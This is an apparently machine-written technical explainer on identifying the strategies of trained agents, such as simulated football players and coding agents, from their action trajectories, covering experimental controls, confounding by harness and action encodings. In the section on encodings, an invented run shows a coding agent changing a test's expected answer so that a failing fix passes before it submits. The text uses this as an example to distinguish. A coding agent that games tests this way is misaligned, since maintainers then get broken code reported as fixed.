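# Telling apart the strategies of trained agents from the actions they take

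## Agents, trajectories and what counts as a strategy

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and acts on it. Most agents today learned their behaviour from rewards or examples, and nobody specified in advance how they should do a task. Two agents can therefore learn the same task and earn the same score but do it in different ways. This section defines the terms needed to identify those ways from a record of the agents' actions, without looking inside the agents. It illustrates most of them with an agent that plays football and one that repairs software.

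Google Research Football is a simulated football game for experiments in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. In one exercise three attackers face a single defender. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, trained agents to win it. At each step such an agent receives the positions of the ball and the players and picks a move for each attacker from a fixed menu. That menu is the action space. The policy is the rule, fixed after training, that gives the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*; its usual notation is π(*a* | *s*). One attack from start to finish is a run, and the ordered record of a run is a trajectory:

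τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T)

Strip out the situations and the action sequence a₁, …, a_T remains.

A coding agent fits the same scheme with one extra part, the harness. The agent's core is a language model, which only produces text, and the harness is the software around the model that turns this text into actions. *TrajMark* (2026) describes a loop in which a coding agent observes the state of a code repository, asks the model for the next decision, executes a tool and records the result. The action space is the set of tool calls: list a directory, search for a name, read a file, edit it, run the tests, submit. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two trajectories for a bug in the web framework Django that a one-line change repairs. With the model Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times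 and submitted a correct fix after 37 actions. With GPT-4 in the same harness, the agent took 36 actions and failed. It found the right file but edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

Terms vary by field. A run may be called an episode, rollout or trial, a trajectory may be called a trace or transcript, and a harness may be called a scaffold or framework. What counts as part of the agent matters more than these names. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the model and the harness together. Measurements in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) support this. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the harness's own editing tool under a general-purpose harness, and 92% under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. For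 a language model, "agent" therefore means the model with its harness and, strictly, with settings such as the amount of reasoning the user has asked for.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A score reduces a whole trajectory to one number, which usually depends only on how the run ended. In the football exercise, three of the policies that Fu and colleagues trained won about 92%, 91% and 93% of their attacks, but in different ways. One drew all the attackers forward to distract the defender. Another played "one-two" passes, in which a player gives the ball away and immediately gets it back beyond the defender. The third used a quick pass and a shot. The training method rewarded each new policy for differing from earlier ones, so some variety was to be expected. But ordinary training, repeated with different random seeds, also produced an average of 2.7 distinct passing routes among four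 policies, so changing the seed alone can be enough to produce variety.

Designers can also produce such differences on purpose. In the card game gin rummy, a player can end a hand by "knocking" with a few unmatched cards or hold out for "gin", a hand with none. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026) describes an agent whose reward favoured knocking. Against random play, it won 99.4% of games and knocked in 97%. An agent whose reward favoured gin won 98.3% and went gin in 22%. Whether two agents visibly differ can depend on the opponent, however. Against an expert, this difference disappeared because gin became rare under every reward setting.

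The evidence is broader for coding agents. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents on six measures of workflow, such as the number of actions and the number of test runs. The agents in each pair shared a harness but used different models, and their solve rates were within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. Because language models vary from run to run, the researchers also split each agent's own runs in half and compared the halves, which differed on three or more measures in under 1% of splits.

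Two agents with the same solve rate may solve different tasks, and so do different work. Badertdinov and Golubev partly address this by comparing agents on tasks that both solved in all five of their runs. On one such task, Claude Opus 5 averaged 67 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol fewer than 12, in the same harness. Opus ran many narrow searches, while Sol read hundreds of lines at a time. These cases were selected, so they show that agents can differ greatly even when both solve a task every time, but not how often this happens.

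### Why compare actions

Trained networks can differ internally in ways that don't affect their behaviour, so comparing their internals is not a reliable way to tell whether they behave differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, which had to complete five jobs before its fuel ran out. The networks learned from the same examples but started from different random seeds. The researchers then compared the resulting policies exactly with a model checker, a program that works out every situation a policy can reach and with what probability. Of the 100 policies, 82 behaved identically, reaching the same situations and taking the same action in each. But by one standard measure of how strongly each input affects the output, the fuel level had more influence than the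 taxi's horizontal position in some of these 82 networks and less in others.

The same experiment also shows that policies can act identically on one task and differently on a longer one. Gross and colleagues took five policies that had behaved alike and increased the number of jobs in the task. At seven jobs, two of the five never finished, one always did, and the other two finished with probabilities of about 0.18 and 0.94. The policies had agreed on-path, meaning in the situations they normally reached in the original task, but the longer task took them off-path. A finding that two agents act alike therefore applies only to the situations in which they were compared.

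A more practical reason is that outsiders can use many of the strongest models only through a paid interface, with the weights and often the reasoning hidden. *AgentTrace* (2026) defines an agent as a model, its instructions, its tools and the software that coordinates them, of which an auditor sees only the tool calls and their results. Agents sometimes explain themselves, but Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, warns against treating these explanations as grounded accounts of what the agent did.

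Actions also let us compare systems with different internal structures. Neurons in one network don't correspond to neurons in a network of a different design, and a handwritten program has no neurons. But all of these systems can take the same actions, such as opening a file or passing a ball. Badertdinov and Golubev could compare 125 agent configurations because a parser translated every tool call into one of the same ten kinds of operation.

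*Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that studies of trajectories observe what agents do but cannot explain why they do it. It addresses this by analyzing the harness's source code, which helps explain the harness but not the model.

### A strategy is a class of trajectories

No two attacks in a football game are the same move for move, so a definition of strategy has to allow for differences between trajectories. The working definition of a strategy is a class of trajectories that are equivalent for some purpose and that recur across runs. The observer chooses a feature φ(τ) of each trajectory τ that matters for the purpose, counts two trajectories τ and τ′ as instances of the same strategy when φ(τ) = φ(τ′), and treats any other differences between them as surface variation.

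Fu and colleagues needed such a feature to count the strategies that their football agents had found. They noted which attacker was nearest the ball at each step, dropped the steps in which the ball was travelling between players, and merged repeats. This reduces an attack to its passing route, a short list of players, and two policies with the same list count as one strategy. If an idle player far from the ball started to move at random, a comparison of raw actions would show a large change, but the passing route, and therefore the strategy, would stay the same. An engineer looking for wasted movement would want to detect that change, and would be right to choose another φ.

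Coding agents raise the same issue. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved one task every time, but Sol made all its edits through small Python scripts, while Opus made about half of its edits by redirecting text into files from the command line. A maintainer who wants to know whether the agent tested its fix can ignore this difference, but it may be the most important one for a security team whose monitor covers only one of these editing methods.

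Researchers have used very different standards for deciding when agents share a strategy. The taxi experiment used about the strictest, requiring the same action in every reachable situation. Labels such as "exploration-heavy", "patch-first" and "test-driven", which *Inside the Scaffold* reports from an earlier study of coding agents, are much looser. Some definitions include more than trajectories can show. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, treats a style of play as a projection of the agent's beliefs, values and intentions. Those may well exist, but a trajectory does not record them, and agents with different hidden goals can act alike until a situation arises where those goals lead to different actions. Defining strategies by equivalence is less ambitious and easier to check.

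### Three routes across a grid

A toy example, which Fu and colleagues used in a slightly different form, makes the role of purpose easy to see. An agent stands in the top left corner of a grid of five squares by five and has to reach the bottom right corner. It can move right (R) or down (D), so every successful run takes eight moves, four of each kind, and there are 70 possible routes. Three of them will do:

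| Route | Actions | Course |
|---|---|---|
| A | RDRDRDRD | zigzags along the diagonal, just above it |
| B | DRDRDRDR | zigzags along the diagonal, just below it |
| C | RRRRDDDD | follows the top edge, then the right edge |

All three earn the same reward. Most people would say that A and B are two versions of one strategy and that C is another, which is right for an observer who cares which part of the grid the agent crosses. If there were a hazard on the square directly below the start, the first move would matter most, and A and C would belong together against B. An observer who cares only about prompt arrival would count all three as one strategy. The action sequences alone don't favour any of these groupings. Methods for measuring distance also have to cope with the fact that A and B make opposite moves at every step, while A and C agree at four steps out of eight.

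### Which agent, whether they differ, which strategies

People who compare agents by their actions ask three questions that are easy to run together.

Attribution means identifying which agent produced a given run. It requires labelled runs from every candidate, and any regularity in them can be used as a clue. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, recorded 14 language models browsing websites through the same harness and trained a classifier to name the model behind each session. For the most recognisable model, the classifier reached an F1 score of 96%, a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. The strongest clues were timing features, such as the delay before the first action and the spread of the pauses between actions. When the researchers added artificial delays and retrained the classifier, it recovered much of its accuracy by relying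 more on other features, such as where the agent clicked. These results do not show how a model goes about finding a fact or choosing a product.

Coding agents have similar habits. In 23% of its test commands, Claude Opus 4.6 used a flag that shortens the printed output, and Opus 5 did so in nearly all of its test commands. That habit could help tell the two versions apart, but it doesn't affect what they test. Badertdinov and Golubev used behavioural profiles to identify the right configuration among 111 in 85% of attempts, but they interpret the profiles as signatures of low-level operation and decline to call them problem-solving strategies.

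A single trajectory from each of two agents settles very little about whether they differ, because an agent that acts with some randomness also varies between its own runs. Comparing them requires many runs of both agents on the same tasks and a measure of each agent's own variation, like the split halves above. Finding a difference may still reveal little about strategy. If one agent takes route A in nine runs out of ten and route C in the tenth, and another has the proportions reversed, they have the same two strategies but use them at different rates.

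To learn which strategies exist, an investigator has to group trajectories and then say what each group has in common. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues did this for combat scenarios in the strategy game StarCraft II in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (2022). They clustered trajectories by their patterns of action and the conditions of the fight, then searched for logical formulas to describe each cluster, such as "the agent will eventually do this, given that". Such a grouping doesn't depend on which agent produced a trajectory, so one agent may appear in several groups.

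In the grid example, whether two agents follow the same strategy can depend on what the observer cares about. If one agent always takes route A and the other always takes route B, a single move is enough to tell which agent is acting, and a test will find that they differ. They still follow the same strategy for an observer who cares about the diagonal.

An investigator first records runs in which only the agent varies, and translates the raw actions into a form that can be compared. The investigator then measures distances between single sequences, and then between whole agents. These distances can be used to group the runs, or match them to strategies already on a list, and to test whether an apparent difference is more than chance. If ordinary runs cannot distinguish rival strategies, the last step is to build a situation in which those strategies lead to different actions.

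## Recording runs so that only the agent differs

If a coding agent runs the tests in half of its steps, the cause may be its model, its harness, the kind of bug, or chance. The action sequence looks the same in each case. So before looking at any actions, an investigator comparing agents decides what may vary between runs and keeps everything else the same. Often the only recordings available are ones other people made for other purposes. Statistical correction can then remove only some of the unwanted differences.

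### What to hold fixed and what to log

Both agents should attempt the same tasks from the same starting states, such as the same repository version and instructions for a coding agent, or the same opening positions or random seeds for a game. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, compared controllers for a robot arm that had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, and tested every controller on the same ten randomly generated layouts of the balls. Software agents can also react to the time of day or to a slow response. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, therefore runs on a virtual clock, seeds every random element and pins the version of each model.

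The harness should also stay the same, including its prompts, tool formats, retry rules and limits. *MedicalHarness* (2026) did the opposite, varying the harness and keeping the model the same. Its list of fixed items is useful for both kinds of comparison: the tasks and environments, the saved model, the software that serves it, the amount of text the model can take in at once, the deadline and the set of random seeds.

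Agents run in the same harness may still get different prompts and inputs. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 38 models in one purpose-built coding harness and collected about 154,000 trajectories. A prompt that asked for "50+ tool calls" got Claude models to act more and deliberate less. Under the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often issued empty tool calls until they reached the target, so the researchers gave them a vaguer instruction. They also turned off line numbers for Grok, which had trouble telling them apart from the text. These adjustments make sense for measuring what each model can do, but in a comparison of behaviour they add a second difference between the agents, since a number in the prompt can affect how many calls an agent makes. The investigator has to choose between giving every agent the same prompt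 and giving each one a prompt that suits it equally well, and report which was done.

Sampling settings need the same care, most importantly temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses each next token, or piece of text. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that one coding model solved 31% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20% at temperature 0, in the same harness. Some randomness remains at temperature 0 because of rounding and parallel processing in the serving software. In two runs on a Django task at temperature 0, a model produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

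Each agent therefore needs several runs per task, and how many depends on the measure. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with typical variation in the solve rate on a 500-task benchmark, nine passes through the benchmark per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points, while a one-point difference takes 36. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how consistently agents behave by running six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, repeated runs scored 0.87 for the order of their tool calls and 0.69 for the arguments, such as search terms. Comparing agents by their arguments will therefore probably take more runs than comparing them by the order of their tool calls.

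The log should contain the following:

- for each step, what the agent observed, the raw action with its arguments, the result or error, and the time
- for each run, the outcome, the reason it ended, and the versions, settings and seeds

Raw actions matter because a summary can hide what happened. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a clinical agent placed a referral in four of five runs on the same case. In the fifth, it tried twice, but both requests were malformed. A reader who saw only the completed actions might conclude that the agent had decided against the referral.

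Failed runs belong in the log as well, because dropping crashes would favour whichever agent crashes more. Outcomes also need checking, as Cowling found 27 contradictions when comparing a human operator's scores with the video and joint recordings of all 1,340 attempts. Alternating between agents helps too, because a change in the surroundings then affects all of them. Cowling alternated agents within one training method but tested the different methods on different days. The room was darker for some methods, so light may account for part of the difference between them.

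### Choosing the unit of comparison

An investigator can compare single runs, saved models, training runs, training recipes, or models with their harnesses. This choice determines what they have to repeat.

| The claim is about | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| what happened in one run | nothing |
| one saved model | runs of that model |
| one training run | runs of several models saved during it |
| a training recipe | the whole training, from new random seeds |
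| a language model in one harness | runs of that pair |
| a language model in general | runs in several harnesses and on several kinds of task |

A common mistake is to record many runs of one saved model and draw conclusions about the recipe that produced it. Suppose that an investigator trains *K* models with one recipe, records *n* runs of each and averages some measure of behaviour. The variance of that average, as an estimate for the recipe, is

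σ²_train / *K* + σ²_run / (*K* × *n*)

where σ_train is the standard deviation between trained models and σ_run the standard deviation between runs of one model. More runs shrink only the second term. Say the measure is the share of steps spent testing, with σ_train = 0.05 and σ_run = 0.10. A thousand runs of a single model leave a standard error of 0.050. Ten trained models with ten runs each leave 0.019, from a tenth as many runs, although training ten models costs more.

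*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs of one algorithm on a simulated running task, with identical settings except for the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the average results differed so much that, by a standard test, they appeared to come from different distributions (p = 0.0016). *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares judging an algorithm from too few runs to judging a species of rat from one run through a maze.

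The opposite mistake is to treat noise from testing as a difference between seeds. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) looked at how reliably researchers can label training problems as too hard for a language model. The labels differed between models trained from different seeds, but testing one saved model twice produced about 81% as much disagreement. The proportion was much smaller in *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which trained small agents in a grid world. There, noise from testing explained 16% of the variance between seeds for a network with memory and 37% for one without. There is no general correction factor, so each study has to include some repeat tests.

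Cowling's robot-arm study covered four methods of training a controller from human demonstrations. Controllers trained on the same number of demonstrations saw the same ones, so changing the seed changed only the randomness of training. Cowling tested a saved model twice on the same ten layouts, and did this twelve times. The two totals differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 individual results changed. If each attempt had been an independent draw at the pair's average success rate, about 44 would have changed. A success on one layout was therefore weak evidence that the model could repeat it. Two totals had to differ by about six successes out of 10 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

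For two of the methods, ACT and π0.5, seeds differed no more than this noise would explain, though the test was too coarse to rule out small differences. For SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, the recordings showed a difference in behaviour. With 200 demonstrations, its four seeds succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of their ten attempts. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 attempts respectively, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). When it did start, the seeds succeeded at similar rates. The demonstrations opened with a pause of about three seconds before the operator moved, and Cowling suggests that some seeds had learned to copy this pause more strongly than others.

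The fourth method, Diffusion Policy, shows why repeat tests are needed even when a gap looks large. With 100 demonstrations, one seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 twice, which suggests a real difference. With 200 demonstrations, the seed that had scored 0 scored 7, but six days later the same saved model scored only 2.

### When the harness differs too

Suppose models A and B have 100 recorded runs each, all the same length, and we want to know which model spends more of its steps testing. Most of A's runs used harness 2, and most of B's used harness 1.

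| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 (10 runs) | 0.60 (90 runs) | 0.57 |
| Model B | 0.20 (90 runs) | 0.50 (10 runs) | 0.23 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

A's testing share is 0.10 higher than B's within each harness, but 0.34 higher over all runs. Harness 2 raises the share by 0.30 for both models, and it accounts for 90% of A's runs and 10% of B's. That imbalance adds 0.30 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.24 to the gap. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when a cause of the behaviour, here the harness, is unevenly distributed between the models being compared. Tasks confound the comparison in the same way if one model gets the harder bugs.

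Confounding can even reverse the answer. If B tested more than A by 0.10 in each harness, the totals would be 0.47 for A and 0.33 for B, and A would still seem to test more. Recording more runs in the same proportions would make the wrong answer look more certain. A classifier trained to identify the model from such data would partly learn to recognise the harness, and could fail when the harness changed.

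Running each model equally often in each harness avoids this problem. With existing data, researchers can instead compare the models within each harness and average the differences. If A had run only in harness 1 and B only in harness 2, no calculation could separate the model's effect from the harness's.

Real gaps often differ between harnesses, unlike the gap in the example. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks across languages, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.92 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, while GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in every harness. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking rules. One came first when the harness included a reviewer and last when the model had to search for the rules, although the evidence that harness effects differed between models was only suggestive (p = 0.07). These are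 differences in scores, but *Beyond the Model* (2026), which added components to a simple coding harness one at a time, attributes such gains mainly to changes in how agents explore and act. If the gap changes with the harness, an average across harnesses can mislead, so the investigator should report each combination of agent and harness separately.

### The A-B-D study: correcting for task and harness

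Public collections of trajectories are confounded in this way because different people ran different models in different harnesses. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, tried to find stable traits of language models in such data using a method called A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data).

The researchers collected 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. They removed trajectories with too little behaviour to analyse, those with unidentified harnesses, and those from models outside the study, such as special-purpose variants. They kept only models that appeared in at least two categories of task, then sampled at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness. That left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, 12 task categories and 50 harnesses.

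A language model labelled every step with categories from the Act-ONOMY taxonomy, such as planning or executing. The researchers turned the labels into 211 features, such as how often planning follows evaluation. A word-counting program measured another 107 features of the agents' language.

To remove the effects of task and harness, Zhao and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model to each feature:

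*y* = μ + α_task + β_harness + γ_model + *e*

Here *y* is the value of the feature in one trajectory, μ is a baseline and *e* is the unexplained remainder. The effects of task and harness are fixed quantities to estimate. The effect of the language model, γ, is a random draw from a normal distribution, one per model. The researchers then subtracted the estimated effects of task and harness from each value.

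The equation must include γ even though nobody subtracts it. In the example with models A and B, leaving it out would raise the estimated effect of harness 2 from 0.30 to 0.38, because most runs in harness 2 come from the model that tests more. Subtracting 0.38 would shrink the gap between the models from 0.10 to about 0.04. For a related reason, the researchers dropped harnesses that had run only one model.

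The adjusted features then had to pass three filters:

- **Split-half stability.** The researchers randomly split each model's trajectories on each task category into halves. Across all these groups, the averages of the two halves had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for the smaller samples. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
- **Cross-task consistency.** Models that scored high on a feature in one task category had to tend to score high in others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
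- **Share of variance due to the model.** At least 10% of a feature's variance had to lie between models, as opposed to between trajectories of the same model. This left 79, of which 31 describe steps and 48 describe language.

Ten per cent is a low threshold, and even for the features that did best, more than half of the variance was between runs of the same model. These traits are therefore average tendencies that predict little about any single run.

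Factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six factors. Two describe the steps a model takes. "Planful" models state a plan at almost every step, and "deliberate" models analyse what they have just seen before they act. The other four describe wording. "Talkative" models write full sentences, "responsible" models use words like "we" and "please", "energetic" models describe their own checking with some enthusiasm, and "absolutist" models often use words like "never" and "all". Zhao and colleagues repeated the whole analysis 12 times, leaving out one task category each time. The planful and deliberate factors reappeared every time, while the absolutist factor was the least stable.

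The factors correlated only weakly with how the models described themselves in a standard personality questionnaire. The average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.11, and none was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Energetic factor and extraversion, which should match, correlated at 0.07. The researchers conclude that models don't act as they say they do. The low correlations could also mean that the factors are poorly matched to the questionnaire traits, since a count of "we" and "please" is a weak measure of agreeableness.

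The correction for task and harness assumes that each harness has the same effect on every model, so it misses cases in which a harness suits one model better than another. It also can't correct for causes that nobody recorded. If people usually ran one model with a high reasoning setting or a carefully tuned prompt, the effect of that choice would look like a trait of the model. Another such cause is how much of a model's reasoning is visible. A model counts as planful if it states its plans in text that the log contains, but some providers hide their models' reasoning. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on this factor, and it's unclear from the data how much of that is due to planning and how much to visibility.

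The labels are also weak. On a sample of 56 steps, the labelling model and a human agreed modestly, with a kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels on which the planful and deliberate factors mostly depend. Random errors would mostly average out over many runs. But if the labelling model tends to label a certain writing style as planning, that error would be stable, consistent across tasks and specific to certain models, so it would pass all three filters.

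### When the same behaviour means different things

A correctly measured difference in behaviour can still be hard to interpret, because a habit that goes with success in one agent may go with failure in another. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 64,380 attempts to fix real software bugs by 126 combinations of model and harness. For each combination, they compared the successful attempts with the failed ones. The successful attempts had fewer errors in 47 combinations and more in 48. Running a test after an edit went with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. Some signals were far more consistent. Shorter attempts, for example, went with success in 111 combinations and with failure in only 4.

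Ma and colleagues suggest that the workflow explains the split over errors. Repeated errors during a long exploration may mean that the agent is lost, while in a tight loop of editing and testing they may be a normal part of persistent repair. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the split. It could produce an even split if errors had no relation to success in any combination, but about 69% of the variation between combinations exceeded what sampling noise would produce.

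It is harder to show that the harness is responsible. Each signal's relation to success varied, and the study estimated how much of that variation the harness could explain. With 43 harnesses, even randomly shuffled labels "explained" 33% on average, and more than 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The harness explained 64% for the length of an attempt, well above chance, but only about 36% for errors, which is within the range of chance. The reversal may therefore come from the harness, the model or something else, such as the difficulty of the tasks, since each combination solved a partly different set of bugs.

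The evidence that harnesses change behaviour itself is stronger. Three models each appeared in six to eight harnesses. With the model held fixed, the harness accounted for between 17% and 90% of the variance in features such as the share of actions spent exploring, editing or testing. Each harness combines prompts, tools and limits, so we can't tell from these data which part made the difference.

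## Turning raw actions into sequences that can be compared

Raw actions are hard to compare because the same step can take many forms. For example, one agent might search a repository with `grep`, while another uses a search tool from its harness. An encoding translates each raw action into a symbol from a fixed list, so that a run becomes a sequence such as search, read, edit. The comparison can't show differences that the list omits, so the choice of encoding partly determines what counts as the same strategy.

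### From keystrokes to intentions

An investigator can describe the same behaviour as keystrokes, whole commands, types of action, phases of work such as "understand" and "validate", or intentions. Three invented runs show what can go wrong when the description is too fine or too coarse. In each run, an agent has to fix a function that parses dates incorrectly.

| Type | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
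| search | `grep -rn parse_date src/` | `rg parse_date` | `grep -rn parse_date src/` |
| read | `sed -n '40,80p' src/dates.py` | `cat src/dates.py` | `sed -n '40,80p' src/dates.py` |
| edit | script changes line 52 of `dates.py` | editing tool changes line 52 of `dates.py` | script changes line 52 of `dates.py` |
| test | `pytest -q` (fails) | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` (fails) | `pytest -q` (fails) |
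| edit | script changes line 55 of `dates.py` | editing tool changes line 55 of `dates.py` | script changes the expected answer in `test_dates.py` |
| test | `pytest -q` (passes) | `pytest tests/test_dates.py` (passes) | `pytest -q` (passes) |
| submit | `submit` | `submit` | `submit` |

In runs 1 and 2, the agent repairs the function on its second attempt. In run 3, it gives up after one attempt and changes the test to accept the wrong answer. A maintainer would group runs 1 and 2 together and keep run 3 separate.

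Comparing the raw commands gives the opposite grouping. Runs 1 and 3 match at six of the seven steps, while runs 1 and 2 match only at the last. File names would also differ from bug to bug, so almost every run in a large collection would be unique.

Action types alone are too coarse to distinguish the three runs, which all become search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit. Splitting "edit" into "edit source" and "edit test" produces the maintainer's grouping. Recording test results would not help, since the first test fails and the second passes in all three runs.

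A label for the agent's intention would also separate run 3, but the actions fit two different intentions. The agent may have wanted to silence the test, or it may have believed the test was wrong.

### Hand-defined action types

Badertdinov and Golubev used a parser with fixed rules to sort tool calls into ten kinds of operation. It pairs each call with its output and matches patterns in the text. Separate fields record whether the target was a test file, what kind of edit the agent made and how it read a file.

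The parser's benefit is clearest when the harness changes. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 used built-in tools more for both reading and editing, and their share of its file reads rose from 5.5% to 90.5%. The parser labels all of these actions as reading, whereas in raw commands the change would look like a different way of working.

Rules label the same action consistently, but the label can be wrong. To audit their rules, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions, and used a label as the reference when at least five models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference for 82.4% of operations, 77.0% of file roles and 68.8% of kinds of edit. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower. However, the six models may share some mistakes. The file role, which sets run 3 apart, is one of the less reliable fields.

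The investigator also has to decide what counts as one step, because a single shell command can edit a file and then run the tests. Log formats also differ between harnesses. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *What Resolve Rate Hides* that Claude Code may spread one model response over several log entries, while OpenCode, another coding harness, keeps comparable information in one place. Their system, TraceProbe, converts both to a common format before assigning each action one of nine types. Without this conversion, one agent could appear to take more actions only because of how its harness writes logs.

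### Merging frequent pairs

With hand-defined action types, a routine such as "edit, then test" takes up several symbols. Byte-pair encoding finds such routines by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new one. *Subwords as Skills* (2023) applied it to action sequences in reinforcement learning, and *Exploring Natural Language Processing Methods for Interactive Behaviour Modelling* (2023) applied it to the logged actions of people using software.

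Take the sequence that all three runs share:

search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit

The pair edit–test occurs twice, and every other pair (search–read, read–edit, test–edit and test–submit) occurs once. Merging edit–test leaves five symbols:

search, read, edit+test, edit+test, submit

Now each remaining pair occurs once, so this run alone gives no reason to prefer any further merge. In practice the counts come from the whole collection. If search–read is the most common pair overall, the next merge gives:

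search+read, edit+test, edit+test, submit

After the first merge, any "edit" that remains unmerged is one that the agent did not test immediately.

Too much merging brings back the problem of unique runs. The sequences "edit, test" and "edit, read, test" share two symbols before the first merge and none after it. If merging continues long enough, each run becomes a single symbol. *CIPO* (2026), which extracts reusable routines from successful runs, therefore limits the number of merges and the length of a routine, and requires each pair to occur a minimum number of times. With a minimum of two, merging in the example would stop after one merge.

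Merging also cannot restore a distinction that the starting symbols lack. If source edits and test edits start as the same symbol, run 3 will always look like the others. A robot arm's actions are continuous numbers that rarely repeat exactly. *PRISE* (2024) therefore first trains a network to turn each action into one of a fixed set of codes, and then merges the codes.

### ProcGrep: 192 symbols for ten coding agents

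Oderinwale used byte-pair encoding to compare coding agents and released the method as a software library, ProcGrep. The data are public logs of attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The study lists ten agents. Seven are models run in the SWE-agent harness, including SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller model trained on runs by Claude 3.7. The other three are DeepSeek-R1 in the DARS harness, Claude 3.5 in Agentless and DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless. SWE-agent-LM-32B contributed 499 runs and the others between 278 and 300 each.

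To choose the size of the vocabulary, Oderinwale used the V-measure, a score for how well a grouping matches a set of labels:

V = 2*hc* / (*h* + *c*)

Homogeneity, *h*, is 1 when every group contains items with only one label. Completeness, *c*, is 1 when all items with the same label fall into one group. The score rose with vocabulary size, levelled off between 128 and 256 vocabulary items, and then fell. Oderinwale chose a vocabulary of 192 items, which scored 0.644.

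The study's text describes this as a match between actions and the procedures they belong to, but its charts show the vocabulary scored against the agents' names. If the charts are right, this way of choosing a vocabulary favours ones that separate agents, even by habits unrelated to strategy. It could also inflate the later identification results if the same runs were used for both steps. The plateau at least suggests that the exact number matters little.

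Oderinwale also looked for each agent's signature transition, the pair of consecutive actions that most distinguishes that agent. The factor in the table measures how strongly the agent overuses the pair relative to a random baseline, and the share is the pair's proportion of all the agent's transitions.

| Agent | Signature transition | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 in DARS | search → create file | 31.6 | 2.2% |
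| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | edit → submit | 15.7 | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | test → test | 12.5 | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 (thinking) | create file → test | 9.7 | 2.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | create file → test | 6.0 | 2.3% |
| Claude 4 | read → read | 5.0 | 60.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | create file → edit | 4.7 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 | create file → edit | 3.3 | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | test → edit | 3.3 | 14.1% |
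| Claude 3.5 | test → edit | 2.5 | 11.5% |

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus have the same signature, and the study also found them the easiest agents to confuse. Claude 4's signature depends on keeping repeated actions separate. If the investigator merged them, as Fu and colleagues did with football passes, read → read would disappear.

A classifier trained on these patterns named the right agent for 85.7% of unseen runs, against a stated chance level of 11.1%, or one in nine. The study's table of agent profiles also covers nine agents, with 2,639 runs, and leaves out SWE-agent-LM-32B. But the text names SWE-agent-LM-32B as one of the two most identifiable agents, so it is unclear how many agents the classifier had to tell apart. This matters little with accuracy so high, since chance would still be 10% with ten agents. The classifier did not depend on memorised tasks, since accuracy changed by only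 0.7 percentage points when Oderinwale kept all runs of a task together in either the training or the test data.

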